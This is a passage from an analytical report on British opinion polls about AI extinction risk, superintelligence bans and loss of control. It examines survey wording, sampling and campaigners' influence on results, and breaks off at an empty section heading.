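In 2024, Public First also asked UK adults to "suppose we succeeded in developing" a superintelligent AI in the next thirty years, and 38% thought it likely that the AI would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Because the question was conditional, respondents could give this answer while believing that nobody would ever build such a system.

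To get from this answer to an overall chance of extinction, one has to include the steps that the question skipped:

chance of extinction = chance that someone builds it × chance that it turns hostile if built × chance that it then kills everyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this century, that it would probably be hostile (a 60% chance), and that a hostile one would have a one in three chance of killing everyone. This person belongs to the 38% but would put the overall risk at 2% (0.1 × 0.6 × 1/3), well below 10%.

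Only 39% of respondents expected AI to be ten times as intelligent as a human by the end of the 2040s. The conditional question separates what people think a superintelligence would do from how soon they expect one, which is helpful if the technology arrives sooner than they expected. But some people may have ignored the instruction and called hostility unlikely because they thought superintelligence itself unlikely. The 38% would then be too low as a measure of what Britons think such an AI would do.

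The wording covers only one route to extinction. An AI might also kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or people might use AI to make weapons that kill everyone. In the same question, 70% thought it likely that a superintelligence would be used to create new weapons. Respondents who feared these outcomes could put the risk of extinction above 10% without being among the 38%.

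The 38% is the share of people who called a hostile superintelligence likely. Reporting it as the chance Britons see of that outcome would also be wrong, because each of those people could have had a different probability in mind.

It is less clear whether the 24% is conditional on a superintelligence being built. Public First asked about the risk from superintelligence alongside the risks from asteroids and climate change, which already exist. Some respondents may have assumed that a superintelligence would be built, especially if the questions just before had told them to. Others may have allowed for the chance that nobody builds one, and so given a lower number.

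Public First also asked more general questions and found wide opposition to building a superintelligence. Only 21% of adults thought trying to create one was a good idea, while 51% thought it a bad idea and 60% considered it dangerous (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024, an edition of the report). Before the poll, 40% had not known that this was a goal of leading AI companies. Two and a half times as many people called the attempt dangerous as saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction. Some presumably had lesser dangers in mind, such as new weapons, and others may think even a 1% chance of killing everyone is dangerous.

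Despite opposition to superintelligence, only 17% of respondents wanted an immediate ban on new research into AI, and 40% thought a ban was a bad idea. Such a ban would also stop work on uses that many respondents liked, such as medical diagnosis checked by a doctor. When asked about advanced AI in general, 40% wanted to slow its development, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. Public First does not appear to have published a later British poll that repeats its questions on extinction.

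## Ipsos on whether extinction is likely

In September 2023, six months after Public First's first poll, Ipsos asked people across the UK how likely it was that AI would lead to the extinction of the human race. Most (54%) said it was unlikely, and 19% said it was likely. Another 18% said neither, and 9% didn't know.

Ipsos surveyed 5,098 people aged 16 and over from 14 to 20 September. Respondents answered in words, whereas Public First's polls asked for a probability and YouGov's asked people to compare AI with nuclear war and climate change. The Ipsos report names no client. It summarises the question instead of quoting it, so the exact wording is uncertain.

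If the question used the words "lead to", as the summary does, it also covered extinction that AI causes indirectly, such as through a pandemic or nuclear war. YouGov listed pandemics and nuclear war as separate causes.

YouGov got its 17% in the days after the Center for AI Safety's statement made headlines. Ipsos got its 19% from interviews three and a half months later, so that figure is hard to dismiss as a reaction to one week's news. The two questions are too different for the similar results to mean much.

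### A better sample

Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, a random probability panel that includes households without internet access. Including them matters more for AI than for most subjects, because people who never go online may well see technology differently. Fraudsters should also find it harder to join the panel in large numbers, because nobody can sign up without an invitation.

The sample was two and a half times the size of YouGov's or Public First's. The margin of error on the 54% who called extinction improbable is about 1.4 points, so that majority is very unlikely to be due to chance. The larger sample helps even more with subgroups. About 1,270 respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, and results for that group have a margin of no more than 2.7 points. A poll of 1,000 would have included only about 250 such people, with a margin of about 6 points.

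A large sample doesn't correct for the absence of people who throw away the letters inviting them to join the panel. If they made up four-fifths of the population and 24% of them thought extinction likely, the true figure would be 23%, and interviewing another 5,000 panel members wouldn't reveal the error. It isn't obvious which way the error would go. People who distrust institutions may be less willing to join a panel, and they could be more afraid of AI than average or more inclined to think the warnings are hype.

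### No time limit

The Ipsos figure looks inconsistent with YouGov's finding that 9–11% of Britons thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime. YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, so its figure should be the higher of the two.

The main reason may be that Ipsos' question apparently set no time limit. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the chance that it happens within a given period is:

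chance of extinction = 1 − (1 − annual risk)^years

With an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of extinction is about 5% over 50 years but passes 50% after about 700 years. Someone who believed this could call extinction unlikely in their lifetime and likely in the long run without contradicting themselves. Few respondents will have calculated this, but some probably had a vague sense that AI would eventually cause human extinction. Others may have assumed the question was about the next few decades and answered "unlikely" for that reason. The 19% is therefore not the share of Britons who expect AI to kill them.

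"Likely" is also vague, though it is more demanding than "could". In a May 2023 Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

### Who answered differently

Ipsos reports that men and people over 65 were more likely to call extinction unlikely. People who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion either way. Ipsos doesn't give percentages for these differences.

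The age difference is surprising. Having fewer years left may explain why YouGov found older people less likely to expect extinction in their lifetime, but it shouldn't matter for a question without a time limit, unless many respondents assumed one. Self-rated knowledge doesn't explain the difference either. Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024), which combines this survey with another from March 2024, reports that younger people claim to know more about AI. If only knowledge mattered, older people would have given fewer definite answers of both kinds. Older people may be harder to frighten because they have lived through several predicted catastrophes.

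Knowledge could be part of the explanation for men, since 33% of them claimed to know at least a fair amount, compared with 17% of women. But more knowledge should also have led more men to say "likely", and Ipsos mentions no such difference.

The finding on knowledge counts against the ideas that people fear extinction because they don't understand AI and that anyone who learns about AI becomes alarmed. It is weaker evidence of how learning about AI affects people, because confident people may be quicker both to claim knowledge and to give a definite answer. The group claiming knowledge also includes professional programmers and people who have read a few long articles.

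### Can people who know little about AI have a settled view?

Only 25% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, including 4% who said they knew a lot. Most (59%) said they knew a little, 13% had heard of AI but knew nothing about it, and 2% had never heard of it. Few people in other surveys thought they understood AI well either. In June 2023, ONS, the national statistics office, reported that 19% of adults said they could explain AI in detail and 53% said they could partly explain it. The UK Government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings* put the share who could explain it in detail at 17% by early 2024.

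In Ipsos' poll, 73% of respondents called extinction likely or unlikely. Even if everyone who claimed a fair amount of knowledge about AI did so, about 48% of all respondents must have given one of those answers while saying they knew only a little or nothing about AI. And although 15% had never heard of AI or knew nothing about it, only 9% answered "don't know", so at least some of that 15% gave an opinion or said "neither".

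These answers may not have been settled beliefs for other reasons too. In July 2023, Trinh Tu of Ipsos said that attitudes to AI were still taking shape, as reported in London Loves Tech's *Few expect AI to create many more jobs than it loses* (2023). Dreksler and colleagues also note that many people have positive and negative feelings about AI at once. People with mixed feelings might answer differently depending on what they had read recently.

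On the other hand, people can have a firm opinion about whether AI will wipe us out without knowing how it works. Most people who fear nuclear war couldn't explain how a warhead works. A view about AI can rest on what someone thinks of governments and technology companies, or on a belief that humans usually cope somehow. A person may have held such a view for years, even if it is poorly informed.

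Ipsos also gave people two ways to avoid taking a side on extinction, and 27% used one of them, with 18% choosing "neither likely nor unlikely" and 9% saying they didn't know. In the same survey, 26% said they didn't know whether regulation was keeping pace with AI. People weren't necessarily much more certain about extinction, because the regulation question had no equivalent of "neither likely nor unlikely", and some of those who chose that answer probably meant that they had no idea. People with less knowledge declined to take a side more often, as one would hope if respondents were answering honestly.

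Results on similar questions were stable over the following months. Ipsos found no significant change between September 2023 and March 2024 in whether people saw AI as more of a risk or an opportunity. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons in autumn 2023 said their first thoughts about AI concerned humanity's survival, about the same share as that spring.

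Stable totals are weaker evidence than they look, though. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, the result would be close to 50% every time, even though about half the respondents would change their answer between surveys. Asking the same people twice would be a better test, and Ipsos could do this with its standing panel. Without that, it seems safest to treat most of the answers as leanings. The 54% probably includes many people who had never thought about the matter and found the idea far-fetched, and the 19% probably includes people who were uneasy about AI in general and expressed this through the answers on offer.

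### What Ipsos has asked since

Ipsos has polled Britons about AI many times since 2023 but does not seem to have publicised another figure on extinction. It polled them about data centres on 18–23 November 2026, and Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) focuses on energy bills, local communities and the environment.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a survey of 3,727 KnowledgePanel members from 30 May to 4 June 2025, which Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) presents as part of a series. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports results from it for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Some of these results can be compared with those of the earlier surveys.

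| Share of UK adults | Sept 2023 | March 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know at least a fair amount about AI | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| See AI as more of a risk to the UK economy | 32% | 33% | 39% |
| See AI as more of an opportunity for the UK economy | 23% | 23% | 20% |

The share of people seeing AI as a risk to the economy rose six points after March 2024. That is three times the margin of error for the difference, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. Over the same period, the share claiming to know about AI also rose. In the 2025 survey, 56% of people who never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it every week. If using AI makes people less worried, something else must have increased worry about the economy by more than AI use reduced it. The gap between users and non-users may also arise because worried people avoid AI.

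More knowledge alone would probably not have changed the share of people taking a side on extinction much. Suppose that in 2023, 85% of people who claimed at least a fair amount of knowledge took a side and 69% of everyone else did, consistent with the actual total of 73%. Raising the knowledgeable group from 25% to 34% of the population would raise that total by less than two points.

In the same 2025 survey, 66% were uncomfortable with weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*. This question concerns a more serious danger than those about the economy, but people can object to such weapons on moral grounds without thinking they will end humanity.

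In September 2026 Ipsos released British results from the tenth edition of Global Trends, its international survey of attitudes. Ipsos (2026) reports that 62% of Britons agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives". That was seven points higher than in 2025, about twice the 2013 level, and the highest since Ipsos first asked the question in 1997. The survey also found that 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, while 49% disagreed. A year earlier, about 42% had agreed and about 41% had disagreed.

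Britons seem to have become more pessimistic about technology. Agreement with the pessimistic statement rose, while agreement with the second statement, which was favourable to AI, fell. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. That could inflate both the 62% and the 35%, but it can't explain why agreement rose for one statement and fell for the other.

The 62% doesn't measure belief in extinction. The statement doesn't mention AI, and people who agreed with it may have been thinking of smartphones, social media or lost jobs. People also often say something is "destroying our lives" when they mean it is making them worse. Agreement was the same across age groups, whereas the over-65s stood out on extinction, which also suggests that the two questions measure different things.

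In a second annual Ipsos survey, the AI Monitor, the same percentage of Britons (62%) said in 2026 that products and services using AI made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Only 29% said such products excited them, down eight points from 2025. The share who thought these products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Across all 32 countries surveyed, by contrast, attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

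The falls in Britain make it harder to assume that opinion on extinction has stayed the same since September 2023, but they don't show that it has changed. People can come to dislike AI products because chatbots make mistakes or because they fear for their jobs, and someone disappointed by what AI can do might even think it less likely to kill everyone.

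## What Britons name without prompting

YouGov, Public First and Ipsos all mentioned AI when asking about extinction, so their results don't show how many Britons would name it unprompted. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked people in the summer of 2024 to type three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", and an estimated 9% of Britons named AI.

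Elsey and Moss work for Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research organisation rather than a commercial pollster. It works with foundations and charities, and one reason for the survey was to learn whether and how to talk to the public about risks from AI. It therefore has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to want a low figure.

| Cause typed by respondents | Share of British adults |
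|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

The figure for nuclear weapons excludes people who typed only "war". When they are included, 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% who named an environmental cause.

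### From typed answers to percentages

Rethink Priorities ran the survey from 31 July to 2 August on Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies. Participants received 30p for about two minutes' work. They learned the subject only after they had started, so people especially interested in extinction had no more reason than anyone else to take part. Of the 1,496 who began, Rethink Priorities removed 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, four who failed an attention check and five who typed nonsense or nothing, leaving 1,452. It then weighted the sample by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in that July's general election.

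That left about 4,000 typed answers to sort. Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of cause, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, put each answer into a category and rated how well it fitted. In a second pass, the model checked each answer against the definition of its assigned category. A person then checked and corrected the results.

The AI category covered answers that mentioned robots, AI or artificial intelligence. Answers that said only "technology" went into a separate category, although some of those people may have meant AI. Each answer could go into only one category, so a virus designed with AI could be counted under either AI or man-made pandemics. The 9% figure may therefore be slightly too low.

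Sampling error is small by comparison. The margin of error for 9% of 1,452 people is about 1.5 points, or slightly more after weighting, so AI and natural disasters were effectively tied. As with any opt-in panel, unrepresentative volunteers could cause a larger error.

Typed answers have one advantage over lists and scales, which is that someone who says yes to everything or clicks at random is unlikely to type "AI" into an empty box by accident.

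### Why fewer people type AI than choose it

The 9% who named AI unprompted is about half the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list in 2023, although both surveys allowed three answers. Elsey and Moss point out that their figures should, if anything, have been higher, because about 90% of their respondents gave three causes, while YouGov's typically chose about two. Climate change did get a higher share in their survey, 58% against YouGov's 38%.

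The difference is larger when AI is counted as a share of all answers. People typed nearly three answers each, and AI made up about 3% of those answers. On YouGov's 2023 list, AI made up about 8% of choices, assuming people chose as many causes as in January 2022.

Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out because they worry about looking silly, and seeing it on a list shows them that it is an acceptable answer.

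The answers about bees support the first explanation. In 2023 as many people chose "the bees dying out" from YouGov's list as chose AI. Elsey and Moss based their 18 categories partly on answers to a pilot survey, and none was for bees, so presumably few people had typed that answer. The list probably reminded respondents of something they would not otherwise have considered, since it is hard to believe that many were too embarrassed to mention bees.

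The surveys were also 14 months apart, and only Rethink Priorities limited its question to a set period, so people who expect AI to become dangerous in later centuries had no reason to name it.

Reform UK voters were the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They tentatively suggest that Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change and so had one of their three spaces left for something less obvious. Conservatives may have had a space left on YouGov's list for the same reason. Men may have typed AI slightly more often than women, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and education made no clear difference.

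### Starting from AI instead of extinction

YouGov has asked people what they think of first when AI comes up. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number...* (2023) reports that in May 2023, 17% first thought of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. In the week of the Bletchley summit, when newspapers were again carrying many warnings, the figures were 18% and 50%.

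Rethink Priorities asked people for causes of extinction, while YouGov asked what AI brought to mind. Someone who first associates AI with work may still name it as a likely cause of extinction, and someone who first thinks of *The Terminator* may consider nuclear war, climate change and pandemics all more dangerous. The 9% and the 18% could therefore be largely different people, and the higher figure doesn't show that the lower one is wrong.

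YouGov's question was also probably less open than Rethink Priorities'. YouGov reports the answers in broad groups, which suggests that respondents chose from ready-made options. The 18% covers only first thoughts, so it leaves out anyone who thinks of jobs first and extinction a moment later.

Some Britons who did not think first of extinction were still pessimistic about AI. Around the time of the summit, YouGov found that 35% of Britons were pessimistic about the impact of AI and only 16% were optimistic. Even if everyone who thought first of humanity's survival was a pessimist, at least 17% of Britons must have been pessimistic without thinking of it first.

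A more recent survey did let people answer in their own words. For *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) asked 2,911 UK adults how they would explain AI, and what it might mean for us all, to a friend who knew little about it. Stone runs the research organisation Diffusion, and YouGov collected the data in December 2025. Nearly a quarter of respondents compared AI to a brain or body, and 22% compared it to a machine. Only 11% used the language of myth or science fiction. One of them wrote "You're playing with fire. Terminator" and another wrote "It is not sentient. Yet", so not all of them were predicting disaster.

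### Whether warnings of extinction move people

If people rarely think of extinction first, campaigners may do better to talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that warnings about concrete harms, especially to jobs and children, work better.

They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

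An October 2025 test compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

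This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. One theme would rank first and another last whether all 18 messages were persuasive or none were. People may also say that a message would make them sign a petition and then not sign one.

All 1,063 respondents were American. The paper's British data come from a separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the UK. That survey did not test the messages, and the paper gives no separate results for Britain. Across the five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. These figures make it plausible that such themes would work in Britain, but they are not evidence that warnings of extinction fail here.

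The authors also have an interest in the answer. Two of the four work for Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that aims, among other things, to "create urgency and encourage action", according to the press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). They take the risk of extinction seriously and want stricter rules on AI, so they have no motive to understate the danger. But in the press release, three months before the message test, the Foundation had already presented jobs and relationships as the subjects that would persuade the public, and the test supported that approach.

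Stone provides the British test that the paper lacks. In the same December 2025 survey, respondents listened to five short recordings about AI policy and moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one as it played. They gave a considered rating afterwards. One recording, about "runaway risks", called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now.

That message did worst while it was playing, starting at 54 and ending at 66. Afterwards its average rating rose to 70.4, behind messages about copyright (75.4), an independent regulator (72.7) and workers (72.2), but ahead of one about innovation and growth (67.1). In Stone's focus groups, some people dismissed the idea of AI escaping control. One called it "scaremongering" and recalled the fuss about the year 2000, and another said you could just pull the plug out.

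The British evidence partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues. The warning about runaway AI made a weak first impression, but people found it fairly persuasive after thinking about it, and it scored only five points below the best message. Stone tested one recording per subject, so it is impossible to tell whether a message did badly because of its subject or its wording. The copyright recording, for example, had the memorable line "that's not progress; it's robbery".

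### Silence is weak evidence of disbelief

People can also believe a message and not act on it. Stone sorted the 48 focus group participants by whether they thought institutions could still do something about AI. Those who had given up on institutions talked more about machines outrunning us, and about dread and exhaustion. The groups were small and the sorting depended on Stone's judgement, but resignation is a sensible explanation for why people might not sign a petition after hearing a frightening message, since they have little reason to sign if they see no way to prevent the disaster they expect.

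Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI ranks low among the public's priorities despite "widespread concern when prompted". They rightly treat this as a problem for campaigners, but it also means their findings are compatible with sincere worry about extinction.

People often worry about things they would not name unprompted. If asked what could destroy their home, most would probably say fire, flood or a storm. Few would mention a gas leak, but if then asked about one, many would sincerely say it worried them, because the question would have reminded them of a danger they already believed in.

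In Stone's survey, only 11% of respondents drew on myth or science fiction when describing AI, but 53% of the same sample were very or extremely concerned, when asked, about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. Respondents also rated this as one of the less likely outcomes, so the 53% is not the share who expected it to happen.

A survey question can create the worry it measures. Someone who has never thought about AI and nuclear weapons may find the idea alarming, tick "extremely concerned" and soon forget about it. An unprompted answer is better evidence that the person had the idea in mind before the survey. But, like a choice from YouGov's list, it gives little evidence of how likely they think the danger is.

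American results suggest that open questions miss many people who take the risk seriously. In a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction before 2100 at about 15%. But only 12% of Americans mentioned AI when the Existential Risk Observatory asked them in April 2023 to name likely causes of extinction in their own words. The gap is large even allowing for people who are bad at estimating probabilities.

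The British 9% may also be out of date, since it comes from a single survey in 2024. The Observatory's American figure had reached 15% by April of that year and later rose to 24%, according to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The last American survey had only 300 respondents, some of whom contradicted themselves, and the Observatory calls its method rough.

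## Campaigners' polls on superintelligence and loss of control

In a January 2025 YouGov poll, most UK adults said they would ban AI that could break out of its environment or become smarter than humans. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the poll. YouGov interviewed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Prohibit AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
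| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Prohibit AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% |
| Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

An AI's "environment" presumably means the computers and software that its developers confine it to. An AI that recursively self-improves makes itself more capable, then uses its new abilities to improve itself again.

These descriptions come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), which summarises the questions without quoting them. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article for TIME, describes the self-improving systems as ones that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. Few people would know the term "recursively self-improve", so YouGov probably explained it. The exact wording matters because an explanation can alarm or reassure people before they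 answer.

The summary also reports only the share in favour of each proposal. If 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, the other 40% could have been mostly opposed or mostly undecided. An earlier YouGov poll for the same client, on 18–19 October 2023, suggests a mix of the two: 57% supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it, which leaves 19% with no stated view, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

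Support barely changed between the two polls. In 2023, 74% wanted public policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% wanted to prevent it from acquiring them at all. The figures for the most similar questions in 2025 were 73% and 60%. At least 13% of respondents in 2025 wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence but did not support a ban on AI smarter than humans, so 73% would overstate support for a ban.

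### Why more people would ban escape than intelligence

An AI that breaks out of its environment has already gone wrong, and it is hard to think of any benefit people would lose if this were banned. An AI smarter than humans could also cure diseases, and some people who worry about it will still want the cures. Self-improvement is somewhere in between, because it sounds risky but people are used to software that updates itself, and many would like a product that gets better.

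Some respondents may also have thought it was too late to ban smarter-than-human AI. In Public First's 2023 poll, 21% of UK adults believed an AI as smart as a human already existed. Calculators and chess programs have long outperformed people at particular tasks, so a ban on "smarter than human" AI could sound like a ban on things people already use.

At least 15% of respondents would prohibit AI that could escape but did not support prohibiting AI smarter than humans. This is a reasonable position for someone who thinks engineers can keep a very intelligent system contained. Many AI safety researchers doubt that, because a system much smarter than the people guarding it might find a way out that they hadn't thought of. If the researchers are right, a ban on AI that *could* break out would also cover superintelligence, and some respondents supported a broader ban than they realised.

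### From supporting a ban to believing in the danger

It is tempting to read the 75% as the share of Britons who believe that AI could really escape human control. For that to follow, three things would have to be true of the people who supported the ban:

1. They had a view about it and weren't just agreeing with a sensible-sounding proposal.
2. They supported it because they feared escape, and not because they disliked technology companies or feared something else about AI.
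3. They thought escape reasonably likely, and not merely bad enough to guard against.

Some respondents probably had no real view. In the 2023 poll, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, while 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. A month earlier, only 25% of adults had told Ipsos that they knew at least a fair amount about AI. The low share of "don't knows" on such a technical question may mean that people will approve almost any safety measure that sounds sensible, though ControlAI treats it as a sign of strong support. In 2025, 76% supported monitoring large clusters of computers, one point more than supported a ban on AI that could escape.

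A tendency to agree with statements doesn't fully explain people's support for controlling AI, though. In the December 2025 survey that Stone describes, respondents had to choose between opposing statements, so they couldn't simply agree with everything. 78% preferred government powers to investigate, audit and if necessary halt risky AI systems, and 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. The wording was slanted, since one statement described the systems as "risky" and the other used "bureaucracy" as a criticism, but a gap of 68 points is too large for those two words to explain.

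ControlAI also named the danger in its questions. Someone who thinks an AI could never break out of its environment can still support prohibiting one that could, because they see no downside to banning something impossible. If a pollster asked whether the law should prohibit toys that could explode, nearly everyone would say yes, but this wouldn't show that parents believe the toys in their homes are explosive.

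Distrust of companies is another possible motive. Perrigo reports that only 9% of respondents in January 2025 trusted technology CEOs to act in the public interest. In Stone's survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Someone who expects superintelligence to make a few billionaires richer and everyone else unemployed has a reason to ban it that is unrelated to escape. But anyone who thinks AI companies are careless also has grounds to think they will lose control of what they build.

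Even people who were thinking of escape may have considered it unlikely. A ban is worth having if:

chance of disaster × harm of disaster > chance of no disaster × benefit lost to the ban

On this formula, someone who thinks a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the benefits of superintelligence would be good should support a ban if they put the chance of disaster above about one in a thousand. Few respondents will have done this calculation, but precaution is familiar. Most people want airlines to keep knives out of the cabin even though they don't expect anyone to hijack their flight. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, also makes a precautionary argument, telling Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligence "until we know how to prove that they're safe".

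Other surveys suggest that many supporters of strict rules are not especially frightened. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of Stone's report, sorts the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The most relaxed group is the "Market Optimists", about 16% of adults, of whom 58% are excited about AI's future and 27% are concerned. They still overwhelmingly support stronger government powers over AI. In Public First's 2024 poll, 24% of adults put the chance of extinction from superintelligence above 10%. Even if all of them supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, they would make up only two-fifths of the 60% who support one.

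The 60% may nevertheless be better evidence of perceived danger than the 75%. Most people see no drawback to prohibiting AI that escapes, so supporting it reveals little. Prohibiting AI smarter than humans could mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. Anyone who recognises this and still supports the ban must think the dangers are serious, though these may include unemployment as well as loss of control. It would help to know how many respondents considered the potential losses.

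Neither of ControlAI's summaries reports a question about how likely people think these dangers are. That suits a group campaigning for laws, which needs to show that the public wants them but not why.

### Concern about nuclear weapons and bioweapons

The December 2025 survey by Stone's organisation Diffusion and its partner CPS Insights asked about catastrophic outcomes more directly. It oversampled Black and Asian respondents and voters in marginal constituencies, for a total sample of 2,911. Diffusion weighted the results to correct for this and reports a margin of error of 2.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300.

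Respondents rated their concern about 14 possible impacts of AI, including these:

| Impact of AI | Extremely concerned | Very concerned | Not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of nuclear weapons | 32% | 21% | 13% |
| Create bioweapons | 30% | 22% | 9% |
| Replace low-paying jobs | 29% | 26% | 9% |
| Improve our quality of life | 10% | 11% | 29% |

AI taking control of nuclear weapons would clearly be a loss of control. Bioweapons are a less clear case, because people could make them with AI's help. Roughly as many people were worried about each of these as about AI replacing low-paying jobs. But 13% were not at all concerned about AI and nuclear weapons, a higher share than for any other harm on the list except the loss of high-paying jobs (27%). Apparently, many people found the idea either very frightening or too far-fetched to worry about.

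In the last row, 21% said they were very or extremely concerned about AI improving our quality of life, which is a benefit. Some may have meant that they were worried AI wouldn't improve their lives. Others were probably clicking down the list without reading. Some of the 53% who were very or extremely concerned about nuclear weapons may have answered just as carelessly, but one can't subtract 21 from 53 to correct for this, because the quality-of-life item was confusing in a way the nuclear weapons item was not.

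Respondents feared some outcomes that they considered less likely, including bioweapons and AI control of nuclear weapons. They both feared and expected the loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paying jobs and the manipulation of financial markets. Stone's chart of these results gives positions, not percentages, so it is unclear whether 10% or 40% thought AI was likely to take control of nuclear weapons.

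Stone concludes from the focus groups, held in April 2026, that participants "actively refused" the idea of AI escaping control. That seems too strong, because the three people quoted in support all came from the same group. Elsewhere in the report, a retired man from the Midlands compares AI to "a God that could destroy our whole society".

Diffusion is not neutral, since its report recommends strong regulation and advises campaigners on how to win it. But the report also advises them against existential warnings, so Diffusion has no obvious motive to exaggerate fear of catastrophe and, if anything, has a motive to understate it. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work, and Stone says the foundation had no role in the design or conclusions.

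### What the client decides and what the pollster decides

A client like ControlAI chooses a poll's topics, strongly influences the wording and order of the questions, and decides which results to promote. ControlAI gave its 2025 results to TIME as an exclusive and released them alongside a statement in which 16 lawmakers from both main parties called for laws on superintelligence. YouGov supplied the sample and the weighting, and must make the full tables available under the British Polling Council's rules.

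The tables matter because clients' summaries can mislead. ControlAI writes that Britons favour halting the quick development of superintelligence, "particularly through" giving the government's AI Safety Institute regulatory powers. This combines two separate results: 73% supported the halt and 74% supported the powers. People who supported both may have wanted the Institute to do something other than halt superintelligence. The 2023 summary also dates the EU referendum to 2017 instead of 2016, a harmless error that suggests nobody checked the summary carefully.

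Pollsters' tables contain details that such summaries leave out. For example, tables on the use of AI from the polling company Verian (2026) show the size of each age group before and after weighting. The youngest group had 103 people, weighted to count as 150, so the results for young adults rest on few interviews.

Question order can also affect the results. In the Diffusion survey, respondents answered six questions about AI policy twice, the second time after seeing information about how favourably people view AI companies. The stricter option's lead grew on all six, by 4 to 10 points. Stone calls this A/B testing, but a true A/B test would show different versions to different people. Because the same people answered twice, the information, the repetition or the questions in between could have caused the change. Whatever the cause, a client might get a higher figure by asking its main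 question late in a survey.

The wording of a question sometimes affects the answers. In the Diffusion survey, adding "rather than relying on technology from the United States" to a question about strong AI laws raised their perceived importance by 10 points nationally. But wording made little difference when YouGov asked three groups of Americans in April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

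Campaigners do not always get higher figures than other clients. The research group AI Impacts lists several American polls on pausing AI. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found 49% in favour, compared with 51% in a Rethink Priorities poll and 56% in another YouGov poll. The institute had asked about a "legally enforced" pause, which is a more demanding proposal and so harder to agree to. In Britain, Public First had a pro-innovation partner for its poll, whose interest was opposite to ControlAI's, and still found that only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea.

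Commissioned polls can also include questions that pollsters might not fund themselves. None of the earlier British polls asked separately about escape, self-improvement and superhuman intelligence, and the differences in support for banning them are informative even if the overall level of support is too high.

ControlAI's 2025 poll may well overstate support for restricting AI. In a 2026 article on preventing AI from going rogue, YouGov reports that 64% of Britons wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, whereas 82% supported a similar measure in ControlAI's poll. YouGov seems to have asked people to choose from a list of measures, which usually produces lower figures than asking about each one separately, so ControlAI's influence as the client may explain little of the 18-point gap. If question wording and order added ten points to ControlAI's results, 65%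 would still support a ban on AI that could escape, but support for a ban on AI smarter than humans would fall to 50%.

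## YouGov on AI as a threat to humanity, December 2025 to autumn 2026

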